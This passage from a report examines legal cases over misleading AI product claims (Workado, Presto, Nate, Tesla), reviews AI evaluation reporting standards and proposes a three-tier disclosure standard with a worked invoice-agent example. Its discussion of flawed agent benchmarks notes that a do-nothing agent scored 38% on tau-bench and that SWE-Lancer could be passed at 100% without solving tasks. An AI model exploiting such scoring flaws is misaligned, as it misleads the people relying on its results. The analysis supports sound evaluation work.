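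The amount of evidence required depends on factors including the product, the cost of testing, the harm a false claim could do and the amount experts consider reasonable. A company that advertises that "tests prove" something must have tests that prove it. The policy sets no minimum number of trials. Crowell's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) advises that the standards for AI performance claims are still developing and will probably require information about how a model was trained as well as how it did in tests.

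A true claim can still break the rule if the company had no good evidence when it made it. The FTC often considers it inappropriate to bring a case if later evidence shows the claim was true, but that evidence doesn't excuse the company. A developer therefore takes a legal risk if it announces a success rate at a launch and runs the trials afterwards.

### A 98% accuracy claim

Regulators and prosecutors have since brought several cases about AI products. The records of these cases carry different weight. An allegation is one side's account, a settlement ends a dispute without a trial, and a finding after a hearing means a judge has weighed evidence from both sides.

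| Case | Claim in dispute | Type of record |
|---|---|---|
| Workado | A text detector was 98% accurate | Allegations, settled |
| Presto Automation | AI took restaurant orders without people | Findings in a settlement, neither admitted nor denied |
| Nate | AI completed customers' online purchases | Criminal allegations, which the founder denies |
| Tesla | The names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" | Findings after a hearing, which Tesla has challenged in court |

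Workado sells a program meant to detect whether a person or an AI model wrote a text, and advertised it as more than 98% accurate. The FTC's complaint in *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) alleges that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers submitted marketing text. On non-academic text, the program was right about 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

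The FTC objected to the choice of task as well as the size of the claimed number, since a detector that is excellent on student essays could be useless on advertisements.

Workado settled, so no court tested the 53% figure. The settlement became final on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Workado may not advertise the accuracy of its detectors without competent and reliable evidence, and it must keep that evidence and email customers about the settlement. The proposed order also required Workado to describe the evidence on its website within a day of making a claim.

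### Human work presented as automation

Presto Automation supplied restaurants with Presto Voice, a system for taking drive-through orders. In registration statements between October 2022 and May 2023, the company told investors that Presto Voice eliminated human order-taking. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, found that this was untrue in *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025). The first version of Presto's own software turned customers' speech into text, and workers in places such as the Philippines and India then entered every order. When Presto began testing a better version in June 2023, workers still had to enter about 70% of the orders.

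Presto also reported that more than 95% of orders needed no intervention. It counted only interventions by restaurant staff, so an order typed in by a worker abroad could still count as automated. Presto later disclosed that, even by that definition, the average for restaurants using its own software was 85%. In January 2023 one executive objected that the company was quoting 95% accuracy to investors "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work".

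Presto settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. According to The D&O Diary, the SEC considered Presto's financial condition and cooperation, and ordered it not to violate the law again but imposed no fine. By then Presto had sold its assets to a group led by the investment firm Remus Capital. Mira (2025) reported in *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix* that the business continued as Presto Phoenix and still sold Presto Voice.

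The charges against Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, are more serious. Nate was supposed to buy things from any online shop with a single tap, using AI to choose the size, fill in the address and pay. Saniger told investors that it worked "without human intervention" except in unusual cases. The April 2025 indictment alleges that the true automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed the purchases by hand (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*).

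Prosecutors allege that Nate had an internal dashboard showing the automation rate, and that Saniger restricted access to it and called the data a trade secret. He raised more than $40 million. The SEC has filed a parallel civil case, described in its *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025). Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges over AI claims* (2025), and the claims in the indictment are allegations.

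The SEC had to show only negligence to establish that Presto had misled investors, while a fraud conviction requires proof that Saniger meant to deceive them. Neither case makes it unlawful to have people do part of an AI product's work. Presto could have described its workers from the start, and investors could then have calculated the workers' cost.

### Tesla's product names

The California Department of Motor Vehicles licenses car makers and dealers, so it can threaten to stop a company from selling cars in the state. It accused Tesla of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and with a statement on its website that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Cars with these features needed a driver's supervision.

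Tesla replied that the DMV had known about the names for years without acting, and that the case violated the company's right to free speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). An administrative judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and concluded that the names were misleading and broke state law. On 16 December, the DMV announced in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) that it had adopted the judge's findings but softened the penalty.

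The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV permanently put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and so avoided the suspension. The DMV confirmed this on 17 February 2026 in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*.

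Tesla complied without accepting the findings. In a complaint dated 13 February, it argued that the DMV had never proved the names misled consumers, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. Konnath (2026) reports in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser* that the company wants a Los Angeles court to cancel the order. The DMV's decision is stronger evidence than a settlement, but a court could still overturn it, and it covers names and website text, not Tesla's 2016 film.

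California customers are suing Tesla over its statement that cars sold since October 2016 had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. In October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that they could not sue as a class because they could not show that every member had been exposed to the statement (Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026). The DMV did not face this obstacle. The court did not decide whether the statement was false, and the case is still pending. The drivers have asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*. Buyers suing together over a launch film could face the same obstacle, since many customers never watch one.

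### Promises and vague praise

The reasonable-basis rule applies only to objective claims. If a company calls its booking agent "the future of travel", nobody can test that, and US lawyers call such praise puffery. "Books any trip in ninety seconds" is an objective claim because a customer can test it.

Concept films usually escape liability because a company that openly presents a film as its vision for the coming years makes no claim about what the product can do today. The film isn't false merely because the plan fails. Under the US Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors also generally can't win a lawsuit over a public company's forecast if the company labelled it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong.

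The protection weakens when a company uses a future feature to sell a present product or describes it as already working. Apple's settlement, for example, concerned Siri features that it had used to help advertise a phone already on sale. Elluswamy testified that Tesla's 2016 film was meant to show what could be built. A caption saying so would have been much easier to defend than one implying that the car already drove itself.

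EU law has a similar exception for exaggeration that nobody is meant to take literally. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, an advertisement can mislead through its overall presentation even if every fact in it is correct. This is close to the Supreme Court's reasoning about the sandpaper. The directive also allows courts and regulators to require a company to prove a factual claim, and they may treat the claim as inaccurate if the proof is inadequate. In the United States, by contrast, publishing the claim without a reasonable basis is itself a violation.

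Tesla has also renamed "Full Self-Driving" to "Assisted Driving" in several European countries. European regulators had flagged the old name as misleading because drivers must constantly supervise the system, according to The News International's *Tesla renames 'full self-driving' to 'assisted driving' in Europe* (2026). But Tesla made the change to help win approval for the system, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026), so the change doesn't show how a European court would apply advertising law to the old name.

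### Legal records as evidence

Legal cases can reveal facts that no outside test would. A drive-through customer who hears Presto's system confirm an order can't tell that somebody in another country typed it in. The SEC had Presto's internal messages, which show that executives knew about the workers and worried about the wording of the company's claims. Sworn testimony is also more reliable than a company's press statement, because a witness who lies can go to prison.

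Like the launches that reporters and engineers exposed, these cases are not a representative sample. Regulators can pursue only a few cases, and they presumably prefer those with strong evidence or serious harm. Settlements are also weaker evidence than they look. Presto's order states that its findings bind nobody else, and a company short of money may accept findings it would otherwise have contested.

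Legal cases are also slow. The DMV's case against Tesla was decided more than four and a half years after the challenged advertising began in May 2021. The SEC issued its order against Presto more than three years after the first misleading statement, when the company's shares had already left the Nasdaq. But an investigation can have an effect much sooner. Presto began disclosing its use of human workers in October 2023, after learning that the SEC was investigating, and by December it had told investors that people were involved in every order at most of the restaurants using its own software.

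## A reporting standard for capability and safety claims

Courts and regulators usually deal with a misleading demonstration after people have relied on it. Developers could prevent many disputes by publishing a few facts at launch, and several groups have already listed what to publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) has a list for the reports that developers publish with new models, and *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) has one for tests of agents. NIST published draft guidance on automated tests in January 2026, and medical researchers have two guidelines for studies of AI, CONSORT-AI and DECIDE-AI. The EU has a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI, and California has a law, SB 53.

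| Standard | What it covers | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | How a developer tested a model for dangerous chemical and biological abilities | Developers and outside readers, voluntarily |
| Agentic Benchmark Checklist | Whether a test's tasks and scoring are sound, and what its known flaws are | People who build or use tests of agents, voluntarily |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Aims, procedure, statistics and wording of claims in automated tests | Staff who run such tests, voluntarily |
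| CONSORT-AI | Randomised trials of medical AI | Medical researchers; a few journals endorse or require it |
| DECIDE-AI | The first use of a medical AI system with real patients | Medical researchers |
| EU code, safety chapter | Severe risks from the most advanced models | Developers that sign it |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risks from the largest models | Developers of those models, by law |

### What the existing standards add

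A developer that follows STREAM states whether it tested the version it released, what tools and scaffold the model had, how long it could work and whether the score is best-of-n. It also gives the average or highest score, the number of runs and a margin of error. McCaslin and colleagues show how much these details matter with a hypothetical model that averages 47.3% over five runs in the standard set-up, but scores 63.7% when it has a better scaffold and a larger budget and the best of five attempts is counted.

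Outsiders can grade a report on STREAM's 28 items, giving one point, half a point or none for each. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three model reports from spring 2025 with the list. STREAM covers only how clearly the developer reported a test, so a high grade doesn't mean that the test was good or the model is safe.

A developer can report a test result fully and honestly, but the score is still worthless if the test is faulty. Zhu and colleagues checked ten popular tests of AI agents and found that seven had unreliable scoring and seven had faulty tasks. In tau-bench, some airline tasks are impossible by design, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed, and the agent should refuse. An agent that returned nothing passed those tasks and scored 38% overall, beating an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-4o. In SWE-Lancer, an agent could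 score 100% without solving a single task.

NIST's draft is broader. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* calls it voluntary guidance, mainly for technical staff. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) welcomes the draft but objects that it treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and precision. The comment asks that repeated runs be a basic requirement and that testers report the worst outcomes and the severity of failures as well as the average. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI evaluators, left most questions about testing agents out of its guide and referred readers to other documents, including NIST's draft.

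Medical researchers have more experience with such standards. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* introduced CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the list for any randomised trial, including the skills users need. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, researchers also have to report how people and the AI interacted and analyse the errors. DECIDE-AI applies before large trials. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reprints its 17 AI-specific items, which include who will use the system and how it will fit into patients' care.

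Researchers follow CONSORT-AI fairly well. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* checked 65 trials and found that the median report met 90% of the guideline, although only 3 of the 52 journals endorsed or required it. However, many reports left out the algorithm's version, so a hospital can't tell whether those trials apply to the product on sale.

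AI developers publish much less detail. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings and developers practically none. Some of the missing settings may be in documents that nobody copied into the databases. For 98.2% of model-test pairings, only one organisation had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time.

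### Rules for the largest developers

Developers that sign the EU code's safety chapter give the EU's AI Office a report when they put a new model on the market. According to Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the report includes all relevant test results and at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each test. Developers normally update the report every six months for their most capable models. They also report serious incidents, within two days if a model has severely disrupted critical infrastructure and within ten if somebody has died. Signing is voluntary, but the code gives developers a way to meet duties that the EU's AI Act imposes whether or not they sign. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators presume developers who follow the code comply with the Act.

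The public sees far less than the AI Office. Signatories publish only a summary, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce severe risks.

SB 53 requires developers to publish a report with each new model. Most of the required items are basic facts such as the model's languages and intended uses, according to AGORA's database copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risks, except reasonable statements made in good faith. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) finds the law "foundational but limited".

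None of these seven standards specifies what a developer should disclose about a launch film or stage event. Unitree could follow every standard that applies to it without disclosing whether someone was steering the H2-X. SB 53's ban on misleading statements could cover a launch speech, but only one about catastrophic risk. The FTC's reasonable-basis rule applies to films, but it requires a company to have evidence for its claims and doesn't specify which facts to publish.

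Another gap is that, outside medicine, none of the standards requires a developer to publish how often a released product makes ordinary mistakes, such as getting a booking or a payment wrong, and how many times people used it.

### A standard in three tiers

The new standard below combines items from the existing lists with others that would have resolved the disputes over launches such as Gemini, Optimus and Presto Voice. No organisation has adopted or tested it. The tiers are cumulative, so a film that includes a success rate needs the items for both clips and numbers.

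**Tier 1: any clip.** This tier covers any video or live event that a developer presents as its system at work.

| The developer states | Reason |
|---|---|
| Version: the model and scaffold in the clip, and whether customers get the same | The company may sell a smaller or later version |
| Attempts: how often this version tried the task, including rehearsals, and how often it succeeded | One success in 20 attempts is much weaker evidence than one in one |
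| Edits and speed: what the editor cut, and how long the task really took | Cuts can remove mistakes, and fast playback hides hesitation |
| Human control: what people did, from preparing the objects to steering the robot | Viewers credit the system with any work they can't see a person doing |
| Availability: who can use the system, where and from when | Viewers otherwise can't tell a product from a plan |

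Most of this fits in a caption, such as "Version 2, third of four attempts, shown at ten times real speed, no human operator, on sale in May". At a live event, the presenter can show the caption on a slide. The caption for Google's Gemini film would also have needed to mention the still photographs and typed prompts.

**Tier 2: any numerical claim.** This tier covers success rates, benchmark scores and statements such as "twice as reliable".

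| The developer states | Reason |
|---|---|
| Task source: who chose the tasks, how, and whether the developer had seen them before | Easy or familiar tasks raise the score |
| Success criterion: what counted, and who or what applied it | A careless check can pass an agent that does nothing |
| Trials: the number of tasks, runs per task and versions tested | The best of many versions may owe its score to luck |
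| Interval: the margin of error | Readers need to know whether a lead over a rival could be chance |
| Pass@k and pass^k, with the same k | The first matters to people who can check and retry, the second to people who depend on every run |
| Scaffold: tools, retries and effort level | Customers may not get the same set-up |
| Cost: money and time per attempt, at the settings that produced the score | A company can otherwise pair its best score with its lowest price |
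| Interventions: how many there were, and the success rate without them | People may have done part of the work |

The standard sets no minimum number of trials. A small company can state that it ran each task once, and readers can weigh the result accordingly. Companies testing robots should report the starting positions along with the source of the tasks, following the laboratory practice that Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend.

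**Tier 3: any claim of readiness or safety.** This tier covers statements that a system is safe, dependable or able to work unattended.

| The developer states | Reason |
|---|---|
| Field denominators: failures in real use, with the number of uses or miles | Ten failures mean little until people know whether there were 100 uses or a million |
| Severity of failures: how many did lasting harm, and how much | An average treats a misspelt name like a lost payment |
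| Worst result over repeated attempts, including hostile ones | Attackers try again, and users meet the rare failure sooner or later |
| Who checked: their names, what they could examine and who paid them | Readers can't judge a check without knowing how free and thorough it was |
| A date for a follow-up report | Early customers and early versions may not be typical |

Reporting pass@k, the best of k attempts, makes a product look good when the task is booking a trip, but it is cautious when the task is a weapons question, because more attempts give the model more chances to reveal a dangerous ability. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that the EU code requires strong efforts to bring out a model's abilities in tests for danger. Developers should therefore state k and explain why they chose it.

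The Princeton researchers' measures of consistency, robustness and predictability would fit in this tier, but requiring all of them would make the list too long for most launches. A developer that wants its agent to work unattended should at least publish how well the agent's confidence separates its good work from its bad work.

### One launch claim, written two ways

Suppose a company launches an agent that reads suppliers' invoices, matches them to orders and schedules the payments. Its film ends with the words "From inbox to bank in 20 seconds. 95% accurate. Ready for your business today." Under the standard, the company would also publish this:

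| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Version | 1.3, the same as customers get |
| Attempts | Eight, of which six succeeded; the film shows the fastest |
| Edits and speed | No cuts; 200 seconds of work at ten times real speed |
| Human control | An employee chose a clearly printed invoice and approved the payment |
| Availability | On sale in the United States from 1 June |
| Task source | An accounting firm picked 200 invoices at random, one from each of 200 clients; the developer had not seen them |
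| Success criterion | Right payee, amount and date without help, as judged by the accounting firm |
| Trials | Five runs per invoice, 1,000 in all; no other version took this test |
| Success rate and interval | 83%, with a 95% interval from 79% to 87% |
| Pass@5 and pass^5 | 92.5% of invoices right at least once in five runs; 70% right all five times |
| Scaffold | The standard product at its default settings |
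| Cost | $0.40 and about three minutes per invoice, plus a minute of a reviewer's time |
| Interventions | Reviewers corrected a wrong payment in 120 runs; the agent did not finish 46; reviewers missed an error in 4 |
| Field denominators | 60,000 invoices at 40 companies from January to March; staff corrected or finished 9,600, and 240 wrong payments went out |
| Severity of failures | The companies recovered 228 of the 240 payments and lost $18,000 on the rest; the largest loss was $11,000 |
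| Worst result over repeated attempts | Without human approval, the agent scheduled payment for 6 of 50 forged invoices at least once in 20 attempts each, and for the worst one 9 times |
| Who checked | The accounting firm and, for the forgeries, a security firm, both paid by the developer; nobody outside checked the field figures |
| Follow-up report | 15 January, covering the first six months of sales |

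The 95% in the film includes the 830 runs that succeeded without help and the 120 that an accountant corrected, so "95% correct when an accountant checks every payment" would be a fair headline. The interval is fairly wide because the 1,000 runs covered only 200 different invoices.

A buyer with 2,000 invoices a month might have a clerk who spends six minutes on each, or 200 hours in total. From the film alone, the buyer would expect the agent to handle 1,900 invoices and leave the clerk 100, which would take ten hours. The buyer could then sensibly let the agent pay unattended and give the clerk other work. At the rates in the disclosure, the agent would make about 250 wrong payments a month, because nobody would be there to correct them. Anyone who sent forged invoices would also have a fair chance of getting paid.

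With the disclosure, the buyer would keep the clerk to approve each payment. Checking 2,000 invoices takes about 33 hours, and redoing the 330 or so that the clerk finds wrong or unfinished takes another 33. The agent therefore saves about 133 hours a month, worth $4,000 if the clerk costs $30 an hour. The buyer would pay $800 for the agent and could expect to lose about $600 to wrong payments, if its losses matched those in the field. It would therefore save around $2,600, before counting any mistakes the clerk used to make alone.

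The buyer may well buy the agent in both cases. A company with a useful but imperfect product can therefore disclose fully and still make the sale, and it is less likely to have an angry customer in July.

### Objections to disclosure

Small companies may reasonably worry about cost. The items for clips cost almost nothing, because the film crew already knows how many takes it shot. In the invoice example, 1,000 repeated runs cost $400 at the customer's price, plus about 17 hours of reviewers' time and the accounting firm's fee. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for STREAM and found that a few sentences were enough for many items. Robot trials are far more expensive, so companies would report how many they ran but would not have to meet a minimum. Field records and outside checks cost the most, and only companies that advertise readiness or safety would have to provide them.

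Reuel and colleagues note that forms people must fill in by hand have rarely caught on, partly because developers end up entering the same facts in several documents. Their system draws on existing databases instead. Much of the tier for numbers could work this way, since testing software already records the settings and the number of runs. Someone would still have to report who was behind the camera during a demonstration, because software doesn't record that.

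Some details, such as the instructions in a carefully built scaffold, are real trade secrets, but a competitor learns very little from the number of takes, the amount of human help or the success rate. Prosecutors allege that Nate's founder called the app's automation rate a trade secret, though investors needed that number more than any other. STREAM lets a developer show secret or dangerous details to an independent organisation, which then publishes a statement about what it saw. SB 53 lets developers black out trade secrets if they describe what they removed and why. The invoice company could likewise publish how many forgeries succeeded without explaining how to make them.

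Companies would also try to game the standard. A company could rehearse a demonstration 30 times with version 1.2, change one line of code and report a single attempt by version 1.3. The rule should count attempts by any version that is practically the same as the one shown. McCaslin and colleagues tried to make superficial compliance harder by replacing vague questions with specific ones. For instance, they ask whether somebody independently reviewed the answer key, and not just how the developer built the test.

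Random samples, as in the EU code, make it harder to publish only flattering examples. Five random runs would include at least one failure 61% of the time if the failure rate is 17%, but only 5% of the time if it is 1%, so samples this small can expose common failures but are nearly useless for rare ones. Tests that developers can't see in advance also help. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a US government programme that runs models on hidden data, though it is starting with image analysis and does not test products in general.

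A caption wouldn't delay a launch, but the tests behind a safety claim might, and a developer that skips them could reach the market first. The follow-up date is meant to reduce that pressure by letting a company launch with the evidence it has, write "not yet measured" where it has none, and commit to publishing the rest. The EU code similarly lets a developer acting in good faith deliver its full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim one. Some delay is justified for a system that could do serious harm.

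The standard covers launch footage when a company invites viewers to judge the system by what they see. It does not cover concept films, slogans or scenes that are not offered as proof of anything. A marketing department might object that a launch film is an advertisement, which nobody expects to read like a scientific paper. This is right about the exempt material, but it is a poor defence of footage presented as evidence of how the system performs.

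The hardest objection is that an honest developer may lose sales if it advertises 83% while its rival advertises 95% for an equally good agent. Disclosure works best when everyone has to answer the same questions, so a voluntary standard may fail where competition is strongest. It is hopeful that most of the medical trials followed the guideline without a journal requiring it, but medical researchers already had a habit of detailed reporting that AI companies lack at launches.

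### Who could enforce it, and what they could check

Journalists and conference organisers could ask for the clip items now. An organiser can refuse a stage slot to a company that won't say whether a person is steering its robot, and a journalist can report that the company declined to answer. Video platforms could add these items to their upload forms. Regulators such as the FTC could treat hidden help as deceptive under existing law, though they would take up only a few cases.

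Large buyers are probably in the best position to enforce the standard's items on numerical claims, because they can write them into contracts. The buyer of the invoice agent could ask for a trial on 200 of its own invoices and pay in full only if the success rate is close to the advertised one. Leaderboard operators can refuse scores unless they come with the settings, costs and number of versions tested.

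Claims of readiness and safety need a regulator where failures can hurt people who never chose the product. NHTSA already collects crash reports from self-driving car companies and could also require them to report mileage. The EU's AI Office and California's authorities cover severe risks from advanced models, but not the ordinary product failures that this tier would need them to cover. California's penalties are also modest. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The new maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year.

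Outsiders can check the price, the availability and, to some extent, the version by buying the product. They can repeat a benchmark if they have the tasks and settings. But they can't easily count the takes in a demonstration, find out who helped off camera or learn how many versions the company tested in private. Developers could keep the raw footage and test logs for five years, as SB 53 already requires for the unredacted text of safety documents. Hardly anyone would ever look at these records, but employees would know that an investigator or a court could.

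Failures that nobody has noticed are the hardest to verify. The 240 wrong payments in the invoice example are only those that staff or suppliers had found by the launch. Some of the 50,160 payments that seemed correct may have gone to the wrong account, and a supplier may not complain for months. The follow-up report should therefore revise the old figures as well as add new ones.
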